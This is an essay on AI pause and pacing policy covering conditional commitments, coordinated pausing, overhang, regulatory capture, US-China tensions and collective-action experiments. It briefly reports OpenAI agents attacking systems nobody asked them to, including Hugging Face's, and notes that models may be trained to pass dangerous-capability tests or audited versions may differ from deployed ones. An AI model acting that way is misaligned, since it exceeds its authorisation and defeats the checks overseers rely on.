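Rules can go out of date faster than habits. Nora Belrose, in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), argues that theory-based safety research has aged poorly, citing a 2016 programme of Stuart Russell's that many researchers now consider mostly irrelevant to modern AI. Lawmakers face a similar problem. Alaga and Schuett, who favour legal requirements in the long run, concede that lasting definitions of "frontier AI model" and "dangerous capabilities" are very hard to write.

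A warning that seems false also makes the next one less persuasive. In 2019 OpenAI, where several of Anthropic's founders then worked, delayed the full release of its GPT-2 model because it feared misuse. GPT-2 now looks harmless, and *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* cites it as a reason to doubt Anthropic's present warnings. Grace answers that nobody can tell how dangerous the newest models are, and that waiting until people are confident of the danger means starting very late. How much credibility is lost depends on the claim. An uneventful year discredits someone who said that current models were about to cause a catastrophe, but not someone who said that governments should have a way to slow development.

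Advocates of waiting also expect political support to grow. Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI, told the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that momentum for safety measures would be much greater once there was clear evidence of spectacular capabilities. Amodei's change of mind fits this pattern. He proposed a slowdown partly because a group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the company Hugging Face, and partly because AI research had recently accelerated.

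Shulman worries that an early voluntary pause would use up the willingness to pause later, when it would matter more. Grace thinks an early pause would make a later one easier, because people would already have the means to pause and know that it is possible. Commenters compared these views with the experience of COVID-19. One said public resentment of the restrictions could make people resist similar measures next time, while another saw the fast American vaccine programme as a model for later emergencies. A third thought an early pause was about as likely as not to help a later one. The pandemic suggests that much depends on whether people think the first attempt worked, so a pause with no clear purpose would be poor preparation for a later one.

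### The 2023 pause letter

A partial test of this dispute came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. No leading developer announced a pause in response.

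Amodei writes that pausing in 2023 "made little sense" because nobody had a good use for the extra time. The models of that time could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He argues that trying to fix their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models do show the failures researchers need to understand. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

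At the time, the letter's signatories wanted developers and independent experts to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. *Is It Time for a Pause?* (2023), an essay from the week of the letter, suggested that researchers could use the time to study the models they already had. Scott Alexander, in *Pause For Thought* (2023), was less convinced, arguing that alignment researchers benefit from more advanced models and that political preparation requires a plan. Grace's argument about machinery also applies, though she made it about pausing in 2026: even a pause that teaches researchers little can make the next one easier.

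Amodei has the stronger argument on technical research, but his point applies less to building institutions. Embedding evaluators, the first step of his own plan, follows a practice from banking supervision and did not depend on the models of 2026. Three years after the 2023 letter, *Pacing the Frontier* said that the world still lacked the tools to pace development. Six months might not have been enough to build them, but developers and governments could have started without a pause.

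### When extra time is worth most

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on existential risk, has put the case for a late pause into numbers. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the risk of launching AI far more capable than people with the deaths it might prevent. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live, or 1,400 if a launch succeeds. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, an immediate launch raises life expectancy when

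(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%.

The choice is less stark if safety work can reduce the risk first. If people have 40 years left to live on average, about one in 40 dies during each year of waiting. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, another year's delay is then worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by at least about two percentage points.

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have the actual system to study. He assumes weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then a slowdown. Under many settings, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and pause for a few months or years before full deployment. This result depends on counting only people alive today. If future generations count as well, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they lower existential risk, as Bostrom showed in 2003.

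The model also assumes that someone can pause at the right moment. In a race, even a short, late pause requires rivals to have prepared an agreement in advance. Someone must also recognise the right moment, and benchmark trends show it late.

Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, gives further reasons why rivals may find it hard to stop late. AI that can do most jobs will be worth so much that companies will lobby hard to keep developing it. AI that speeds up safety research will probably speed up capability research even more, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. If one person with a good model can do the work of a research team, inspectors will struggle to find hidden projects. Dickens grants that mass job losses could create enough public anger to outweigh these obstacles.

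People on different sides of the dispute often agree about preparation. Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI's effects, tentatively prefers an international pause in two years to one now, but he supports efforts to make a pause more likely because the world may well need one by then. *We're not ready* (2023) favors an immediate worldwide pause but expresses uncertainty about whether a partial pause would be good.

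### Promising now to act later

Conditional commitments are a compromise between pushing early and waiting. A developer that promises to pause if its model passes a stated danger level does not have to claim that today's models are dangerous, and it gives up nothing until a model passes that level. But it is hard to decide when that has happened. In an August 2026 letter that Mowshowitz reproduces, US Senator Bernie Sanders reminded the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta of their companies' conditional promises to halt development and told them, "That moment is here." Such a promise is weak if the company that made it also judges whether the condition has been met.

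Alaga and Schuett tried to solve this problem by tying the promise to tests and extending it to every frontier developer. Their scheme, coordinated pausing, has five steps:

1. Developers or outside assessors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it. The developer does the same with similar models, restricts access to any already in use, and stops publishing related research.
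3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
4. The first developer isolates the model, protects it from theft, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards. Other developers strengthen their own safeguards where needed.
5. Developers resume only when they reach a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

There are four versions, which differ mainly in who has authority:

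| Version | Who checks compliance | Who decides when to resume | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and public pressure | Each developer | One developer can ignore the pressure |
| Pausing agreement | The developers, under a contract with penalties | The developers together | A developer can pay the penalty and carry on |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests every developer's models | The auditor | Developers may not trust one auditor with so much power |
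| Pausing requirements | A regulator | The regulator | Laws take time, and companies may lobby to weaken them |

Alaga and Schuett consider the mutual auditor the most promising balance between what would be good for society and what developers might accept. They think governments should eventually legally require pausing. An auditor may also reduce the risk of breaking antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that restrict competition, because developers would not have to discuss their plans with each other.

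Much of the scheme depends on what counts as failing a test and which models are similar enough to pause, but it defines neither. If the threshold for failure is low, repeated false alarms will erode support, while a high threshold may let a dangerous model pass. Developers might also train models to pass the tests, or deploy a version that differs from the one the auditor saw. Because developers cannot withdraw a model that anyone could download, Alaga and Schuett propose that participants keep their frontier models closed.

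A pause can also create risks. If developers keep improving their methods while they wait, they may build up an overhang, a stock of unused advances that produces a sudden jump in capabilities when training resumes. Safety research can add to the overhang, since some techniques that make models safer also make them more capable. And when developers are notified that a rival's model has failed a test for dangerous capabilities, they all learn that the rival is probably ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, such knowledge makes teams take more risks.

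The scheme also needs every important developer to take part. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought fears of China catching up during a pause were overblown, partly because Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier models. That reason no longer holds, since Chinese companies now compete at the frontier. Alaga and Schuett also acknowledged that nobody had tested the scheme, and that its supposed benefits rested mainly on "abstract plausibility considerations".

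### A worked example

The arguments on both sides come down to a comparison of small probabilities. The following numbers are invented.

Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20%, and an agreement with reliable checks would cut it to 12%. Suppose also that a campaign would raise the chance of such an agreement by 5 percentage points. Its expected benefit is 5% of the 8-point reduction, or 0.4 points. But the campaign also has a 10% chance of producing a bad agreement that adds 3 points of risk, for example by stopping only the most careful developers. The expected harm is 10% of 3 points, or 0.3 points, so the campaign lowers the risk by 0.1 points overall.

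A modest change to any one of the four assumptions makes the campaign harmful:

| Changed assumption | Benefit (points) | Harm (points) | Net reduction in risk (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| The campaign adds 3 points to the chance of a good agreement, not 5 | 0.24 | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| The good agreement cuts risk to 15%, not 12% | 0.25 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| The chance of a bad agreement is 15%, not 10% | 0.40 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
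| The bad agreement adds 5 points of risk, not 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.10 |

The calculation so far ignores how an early campaign affects later ones, which Grace and Shulman disagree about. If people see the campaign as a false alarm, and this lowers the chance of a good agreement later by 1.25 percentage points, the expected loss is 1.25% of 8 points, or 0.1 points, which cancels the whole benefit. If the campaign instead leaves behind contacts and tools that raise the later chance by the same amount, its benefit doubles. Nobody can estimate such effects to within a percentage point or two, so nobody can be confident that a campaign like this one does more good than harm.

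Advocates can respond by choosing work that is less likely to do harm. Suppose a project to build checking tools adds only 2 points to the chance of the good agreement, but has a 2% chance of contributing to the bad one. Its benefit is 0.16 points and its harm is 0.06, so it also lowers the risk by 0.1 points. If bad agreements turn out to be twice as harmful as expected, the tool project still lowers the risk by 0.04 points, while the campaign raises it by 0.2.

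## How cooperation on AI could raise risk

The campaign in the worked example had a 10% chance of producing an agreement that made the world less safe. People who promote cooperation can lower that chance if they know how such agreements go wrong. Partners may learn things that make their own models more capable. Careful developers may slow down while others carry on, or a pause may end in a sudden jump in capabilities. Rules may protect the companies that helped write them, and a country outside an agreement may treat it as an attack. Frontier developers have never slowed down together, so the evidence for these dangers is mostly argument, with a few measurements.

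### Sharing that spreads capabilities

A careful developer needs a lead to slow down safely, and sharing research can shrink that lead. Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that when developers publish their code and algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them can build systems close to the frontier. The leader then cannot stop to add safeguards without losing first place. In his example, a safeguard takes six months to design and test after the rest of the system works. A developer with a one-year lead could add it and stay ahead, but one with a three-month lead could not.

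Having more competitors also makes it more likely that at least one is reckless. If each independently has a 10% chance of being willing to proceed without adequate safeguards, the chance that at least one is willing is 19% with two competitors, 41% with five and 65% with ten.

Sharing only safety research reduces the risk of spreading capabilities but does not remove it, because some safety methods also make models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly, made models both safer and more useful. Testing can spread capabilities too, because testers look for ways to improve a model's performance to find out how much harm it could do. Simply telling models to "think step by step" made them much better at many tasks, and developers have since built that instruction into some products.

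Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined four areas of joint work, with the United States and China as their main example. For each, they asked whether cooperation could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival more than oneself, expose secrets about other sensitive technologies, or give a rival a chance to do damage.

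| Area | A main danger | A safer form |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | A partner hides a flaw in the tools that lets it fake compliance | Develop the tools in public and pay people who find flaws |
| Shared protocols | A country steers a standard towards its own companies' interests | Write down practices that all parties already know |
| Shared infrastructure | A partner uses shared computing power to build harmful systems | Share software for running tests |
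| Evaluations | A partner uses the testing techniques to improve its own models | Work on making tests reliable, or on subjects such as biased answers |

Bucknall and colleagues judged verification and protocols the easier areas for rivals to cooperate on, without ruling out the other two. A method for proving how much computing power a training run used, for example, does little to improve anyone's models. Their assessment is expert judgement, not evidence from actual attempts at cooperation, and it covers only the risks of cooperating. It is still encouraging for pacing, because a pacing agreement needs verification more than anything else.

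Bostrom considered openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good" as long as it does not reveal too much else. Developers get more objective feedback on what a system can do than on whether it is safe, so optimism distorts their beliefs about safety more easily, and outsiders can correct that optimism. Aid for peaceful nuclear programmes has sometimes spread weapons capability. But in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, which Bucknall and colleagues note were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

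Bostrom thought that sharing would have little downside while advanced AI was still far off, since the information would spread anyway before the final stage. A developer could start out open and stop sharing later. That argument is weaker now that near-full automation of AI research is plausible within about a year. Sharing information about who is ahead also calls for caution, because it can intensify a race in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

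Partners can therefore share failure reports and tools for checking compliance, but withhold techniques that raise performance. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing whole models in tiers, with a developer making a model more openly available only after a rigorous risk assessment and evidence that it is safe.

### When only careful developers slow down

If only the most careful developers stop, the others catch up, attract the customers and researchers, and eventually decide how much care goes into the most capable systems. The same thing happens if everyone signs an agreement but some cheat, as parties to some past treaties did.

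The size of the lead determines how long a developer can stop before this happens. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimated the lead over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. For each model, he looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index that allows comparison over time. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

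If closed developers stopped for six months and open-weight developers advanced as fast as the closed ones recently had, the open-weight developers would catch up after about three months and finish about three months ahead. Once a model's parameters are published, nobody can recall the copies or make users keep the safeguards, even if the developer is careful. A company that stopped alone might lose its lead even sooner, because other closed developers may be closer behind it.

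The estimate of three months is uncertain. The gap was only 64 days when Kimi's parameters came out on 4 November, and it has grown by a day each day since. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Public scores may therefore make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released, which would make the true gap longer.

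The best reply to this worry is that followers depend partly on the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that a developer that is behind can train its model on the outputs of a better one. If the leaders released nothing new, followers would lose this help and have to find out for themselves which methods work. Catching up would then take longer than past gaps suggest. Rivals might also slow down in response. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, even a modest chance of this can make it worthwhile for a leader with a small lead to slow down first.

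The American government has shown little sign of following. President Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China on AI and said "I want to keep it that way", according to a TechRadar article titled *Pacing the Frontier*, like the employees' letter. John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will too.

A careful developer can limit its exposure by making restraint conditional. It can promise to stop once named rivals have made the same promise, and let the promise lapse if one of them moves ahead. If it acts alone, it can keep the pause much shorter than its lead. It can also begin with steps that barely slow it down, such as admitting embedded evaluators, because these prepare for a joint slowdown whether or not one follows.

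### A sudden jump after a pause

An overhang can build up while developers pause training, because chip makers may keep producing chips and researchers may keep finding more efficient algorithms.

The size of the jump depends on what the pause covers. Anthropic's example of a normal year, in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, gives a rough idea of the growth in the effective computation available for training:

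| What developers stop | Overhang after one year | Overhang after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | 9-fold | 81-fold |
| Large training runs and purchases of new chips | 3-fold | 9-fold |
| Large training runs, chip purchases and research on algorithms | None | None |

The figures for the first two rows are probably too high. Researchers need large experiments to test some algorithms, and investors would buy fewer chips if nobody could use them to train new models. But the calculation shows why a pause on only the largest training runs, which are the easiest thing to check, leaves the largest overhang.

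Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise a similar problem with threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects. Such threats could stop work at large data centres for a while, but hardware and algorithms would keep improving. Developers could eventually pass today's frontier without large data centres, and their projects would then be much harder for inspectors to detect. An overhang would therefore make compliance with a long pause harder to check and the end of the pause more dangerous.

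Defenders of a pause can answer that the jump only takes developers to where they would have been anyway. They can add that safety researchers would have gained a year, so the world would be no worse off than without the pause. This is a good answer if researchers can prepare for the next models by studying existing ones, but a weaker one if they need to see each new level of capability before they can make it safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from the systems at each level. A large jump could leave them no time with the levels in between.

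Pacing avoids most of this problem because developers still move through each level, but more slowly. After a full pause, they could restart in steps. In Anthropic's example, a training limit that triples every six months would match the normal pace. Developers would stay a year behind the path they would have taken without the pause, and no step would be larger than threefold. But the unused chips and methods would still exist, so a developer that broke the agreement could gain a great deal quickly. The parties therefore need to limit both the build-up of chips and methods during the pause and the speed of the restart, and they should agree on these limits before the pause begins.

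### Rules that protect incumbents

Leading AI companies can use safety rules to keep competitors out. They know the most about the technology, so officials ask them for advice, and they recommend the tests and audits they already carry out. Smaller developers then have to pay for the same procedures from much lower revenue. For example, a rule that costs $20 million a year takes 0.1% of revenue from a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% from one that earns $100 million. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains this kind of influence over its own regulation.

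In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) criticizes the plan that Amodei published in September. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere and that outside evaluation, common rules for AI companies in democracies and coordination with China could all be good ideas. But he argues that every proposal benefits Anthropic, which was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the company could revise any proposal that got in its way.

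Karpf is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are there because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators at an AI company. He says Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn similar salaries, the money will come from the company's investors. If they earn a fifth as much, many will eventually apply for jobs at the company. He expects the relationship to resemble the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's accounts before Enron collapsed in fraud.

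METR's work at Anthropic provides some evidence on each side. METR said publicly that Anthropic might have crossed its threshold for automated research earlier than the company acknowledged, but Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence. SE Gyges, a critic whom Karpf quotes, also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, shares the suspicion about motives but draws a different conclusion. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports his view that companies do not need Washington's permission to slow down. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks wants them to ask for nothing in return, and thinks AI companies should be disciplined by product liability rather than a system of government approval. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to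 AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic". Axios later reported that he had called the legislation Amodei outlined in November "regulatory capture".

A proposal can help its author and still be good policy, so evidence of self-interest justifies examining the details but not rejecting the plan. Sacks's alternative has two gaps. A company that slows down alone may lose its lead, and companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law. Liability gives developers a reason to be careful, and Constantin notes that strict European rules take effect on 9 December. But liability is a weaker deterrent against a catastrophe that costs more than the company owns, because the company could not fully compensate the victims.

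An agreement can more easily address Karpf's objection. A government could require developers to give evaluators access, and pay the evaluators through a levy on all frontier developers so that none depends on the company it examines. It could also make evaluators wait before taking a job at a company they have examined. Finally, it could apply the most expensive duties only to developers whose models exceed a capability threshold, so that a small company would face those costs only once its models were as dangerous as the leaders'.

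Cooperation can concentrate political power as well as commercial power. Bostrom notes that a small group of developers can coordinate more easily but is also more likely to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count such a group's misuse of obedient AI among the possible catastrophes, and solving alignment would not prevent it. A joint project that pools the best models and most of the chips could therefore reduce the risk of an accident while increasing the risk that a few people seize control. Governments can limit this danger by leaving the models with separate developers and giving a common body only the power to inspect them.

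Bostrom suggests that competing AI developers could own shares in one another, so that each gains from a rival's success and has less reason to rush. But they would also have less reason to compete on price or to report each other's failures.

### Agreements that a rival bloc sees as hostile

Countries that slow AI development together may worry that a rival will overtake them, so they may limit their own developers and also try to hold the rival back. The rival concludes that they are trying to preserve their lead, and refuses to join the slowdown. If it also speeds up or hides its work, the first group has good reason to abandon its own limits.

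The reaction to Amodei's September essay showed the beginning of this process. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei proposed that the United States and China coordinate on AI development, but in the same essay urged the American government to block sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Amodei also wanted action against chip smuggling and China's use of data centres abroad, and warned that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world.

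Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI, according to *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Guo called on all parties to promote "open and inclusive" development together. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) notes that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, planned to meet within days and that observers expected AI governance to be on the agenda.

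It is hard to tell how much of Beijing's objection was to slowing down. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) and The News International present the reply as an answer to Amodei's call for limits on China. Xinhua presents it as a response to calls for slower development by Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, and also mentions Amodei's remarks about China. A ministry's public statement is also weak evidence of what a government would accept in private. At the least, by calling for both a slowdown and limits on China, Amodei made it easy for Beijing to dismiss the slowdown without discussing it.

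Supporters of chip restrictions can answer that democracies will never slow down unless they have a secure lead. A longer lead does let the leading side pause for longer on its own. But it can also make a joint slowdown harder. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader with a large lead would rather keep racing than let its rival catch up. Raschka's figures also suggest that the restrictions have not produced a long lead over Chinese developers so far.

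The United States and China do not have to settle their dispute over chips before they cooperate on AI safety. In November 2024, while American chip controls were in force, their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Negotiators could likewise keep export policy out of a safety agreement. If a group of democracies starts alone, it could brief Beijing before announcing anything, publish the terms on which other countries can join, and invite Chinese researchers to help design the tools for checking compliance.

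### Whether a decisive lead would be safer

Some people think these dangers make it simpler to try to win the race to superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence will give its owner "a decisive economic and military advantage". He wrote that China was still a serious contender and that the survival of the free world was at stake.

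Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat this as an example of a wider view, which rests on four assumptions:

- Developers can build AGI soon.
- Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not will be able to dominate everyone else.
- A country's security depends on who gains that power.
- Another country is racing or will probably do so.

Supporters add that more advanced models help alignment researchers, so slowing down would also slow safety work. Bostrom also argues that a leader far enough ahead can pause, or use a safer system that performs less well, without falling behind. Cooperation that reduces the lead would remove these options.

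Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply with a sequence of payoff tables like those for the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. They start with values that make racing the best choice and change one value after each part of their argument. The last column, calculated from their numbers, shows how confident a country must be that its rival will hold back before holding back becomes the country's own better choice.

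| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | None is enough |
| Racing is more dangerous than supporters think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | None is enough |
| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Even 100% gives only a tie |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | More than 33% |

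Their first change accounts for the danger of catastrophes such as loss of control, a preventive war or an accidental nuclear escalation. It makes the outcome worse when both countries race. But in this table each country still does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so the danger is not enough to make either hold back.

The second change reflects doubts about what the winner would gain. An AI system slightly better than a rival's may not bring military dominance. A rival could also steal the leading model, because few companies can protect their models from a determined state. Or it could sabotage the data centre where the leader trains the model. The third change raises the value of holding back together from 3 to 5 and turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

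Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact values. This is true for identifying which game the countries are playing, but a country that is unsure whether its rival will hold back also needs the values. If holding back together is worth 3.5 instead of 5, the game is still a stag hunt, but the confidence a country needs that its rival will hold back doubles from 33% to 67%. If it is worth 3, holding back is as good as racing only when the country is certain that its rival will do the same.

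The result therefore depends mostly on how much countries would gain from cooperation, and the paper does not estimate how likely they are to achieve it. Someone who doubts that a treaty could detect cheating would reject the value of 5. Defending that value would require evidence that checks work in practice, which a payoff table cannot provide.

The table may also understate the case for holding back, since the paper notes that human extinction could be much worse than a rival's victory. If both countries racing were worth −1 in the final table, below the 0 for holding back alone, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced. The paper does not rely on this argument, and it takes no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

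They consider such certainty unrealistic. In 2025 they argued that no real race to AGI was under way, because governments invested little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries and many leading models were open-weight. They warned that racing could convince a rival that it had to race too. The claim that there was no real race looks weaker after Trump's remark, reported by TechRadar, that "whoever wins AI, wins". But Chinese developers still publish some of their best models, which a country trying to keep a decisive lead to itself would be unlikely to allow.

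A lead of about three months over those models is also far from decisive on its own. It could become decisive if automated research let the leader extend it quickly, but that is also when the leader would find it hardest to control its own systems. A policy of winning first and making AI safe afterwards depends on the leader stopping in time, while its rivals have strong reasons to steal its models or sabotage its work. A moderate lead is useful mainly if the leader is prepared to use some of that time to make its systems safer. Countries can keep such a lead while working with rivals on verification, since that work reveals little about how to build better models.

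### Warning signs and safeguards

Each danger has signs that the people running an agreement could look for before much harm is done:

| Mechanism | Warning sign | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing spreads capabilities | Partners ask for techniques that raise performance, or their models improve soon after joint work | Share checking tools and failure reports, and keep performance techniques private |
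| Only careful developers slow down | The planned pause is longer than the lead, or major rivals have promised nothing | Make restraint conditional on rivals, and let it lapse if one moves ahead |
| Overhang after a pause | Developers keep buying chips and improving algorithms while training has stopped | Limit the build-up, and agree on a gradual restart in advance |
| Rules protect incumbents or concentrate power | Leading companies draft the rules and pay the evaluators, or one body controls most of the models and chips | Fund evaluators through a levy, tie duties to capability, and separate inspection from control of the models |
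| A rival bloc sees hostility | Negotiators combine safety limits with measures to weaken the rival, or the rival first hears of the plan from the news | Negotiate export policy separately, brief the rival early, and publish terms for joining |

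## Experiments and war games on avoiding a shared disaster

An agreement to slow down works only if its members are willing to accept losses from holding back as the danger approaches. Nobody can test AI developers in advance, but researchers have tested volunteers in a simplified version of the problem. Each member of a group holds some money, and all of them lose much of it unless the group gives up enough in total. Other researchers have asked people to play the governments and companies in an AI race. These role-plays are closer to the real situation than the laboratory games, but they produce mostly impressions rather than results that can be counted.

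### Paying to prevent a common loss

Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the best-known game of this type in 2008. Six people each received €40. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, which needed €120 by the end. If the group reached the target, players kept whatever they had not contributed. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing everything they had left, depending on the version.

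A player who pays an equal share of the target contributes €20 and keeps €20. If nobody contributes, each player can expect to keep €4 at a 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Paying is therefore clearly worthwhile only at 90%. No group reached the target at 10%, where not paying was a sensible gamble, and one of ten reached it at 50%. At 90%, only five of ten groups reached it, even though every member had good reason to prevent the loss.

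That failure rate is uncertain. When other researchers repeated the 90% version in 2018, for *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, every group reached the target. The original five successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between about 19% and 81%, and the two sets of players may have differed in how much they trusted strangers.

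### When nobody knows where the danger begins

AI developers do not know which level of capability is too dangerous, whereas Milinski's players knew exactly how much was enough to avoid disaster. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested how much this kind of uncertainty matters, using 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, divided into groups of ten.

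Each player could contribute up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip earned each member of the group €0.05, whoever had paid for it. If the group contributed too few chips, every member lost €15. Players first proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution, neither of which was binding. Then they all contributed at the same time. In half of the groups, players knew that they needed 150 chips. In the other half, they knew only that a computerised wheel would afterwards pick the number needed, between 100 and 200.

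Eighteen of the 20 groups that knew the threshold avoided the loss, but none of the 20 groups that did not know it did. Average contributions were above 150 chips when players knew the threshold and no more than 80 when they did not. Yet players who did not know the threshold proposed higher targets, about 166 chips on average. They told Barrett and Dannenberg that they used their proposals to motivate others.

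Cooperation collapsed because uncertainty about the threshold changed the payoffs from those of a stag hunt to those of a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the threshold is known to be 150 chips and the other nine players give 15 each. A player who also gives 15 ends with €32.50, while one who gives nothing ends with €22.75 because the group falls short. These totals, like those below, include a €20 reserve that players could not spend on chips. Now suppose the threshold is unknown and the other nine give 20 chips each. A player who also gives 20 ends with €30, but one who gives nothing ends with €37 on average, because 180 chips still have an 80% chance of reaching the threshold. Every player therefore has a reason to give nothing, and if they all do so, each ends with €16.

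In a follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, worked out how much uncertainty cooperation could survive. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range *R* chips wide, one more chip raises the chance of safety by 1/*R*, which is worth €15/*R* to the player who buys it. An expensive chip costs that player €0.95 after the €0.05 return. Buying it pays if

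15/*R* > 0.95,

so cooperation should hold when the range is narrower than about 15.8 chips and fail when it is wider. Groups behaved much as predicted:

| Possible thresholds (chips) | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 (the rest had at least a 30% chance) | 80% |
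| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 (one had a 7% chance) | 18% |

The first and last rows match the 2012 results exactly and probably come from the same games, so the follow-up is only partly independent evidence. In the middle rows, which are new, widening the range from 10 chips to 20 was enough to end cooperation.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not have this effect. Ten of the 2012 groups knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all ten succeeded. However, when the threshold is known, cooperation can be stable in this game at any loss above €5.25, so no player had reason to think that the disaster was too small to matter. A developer who expects little harm from advanced AI might think that it is.

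Uncertainty about AI may also be worse than the uncertainty of a wheel spin, because nobody can state the odds for AI. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports an experiment in which groups did particularly badly when they did not know how likely each possible threshold was. Groups did better if members signalled early that they were willing to contribute and to share the burden fairly.

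### Warnings that arrive halfway

Developers might learn more about the danger as they approach it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether a warning partway through a game can rescue cooperation that began under uncertainty. Groups of six played ten rounds, and each player had $40. Some groups knew that they had to contribute $120 in total to avoid disaster. The others knew only that this threshold was between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of the uncertain groups received a surprise warning that narrowed the range to $84–156 or to $108–132.

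In a later experiment, Hurlstone, White and Newell made the warning more alarming (*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*). They recruited 750 adults online and put them in groups of five. Groups that would receive a warning first knew only that the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned that it was around 150. Two sets of comparison groups faced the higher threshold from the start, one knowing it exactly and the other knowing only that it was between 100 and 200.

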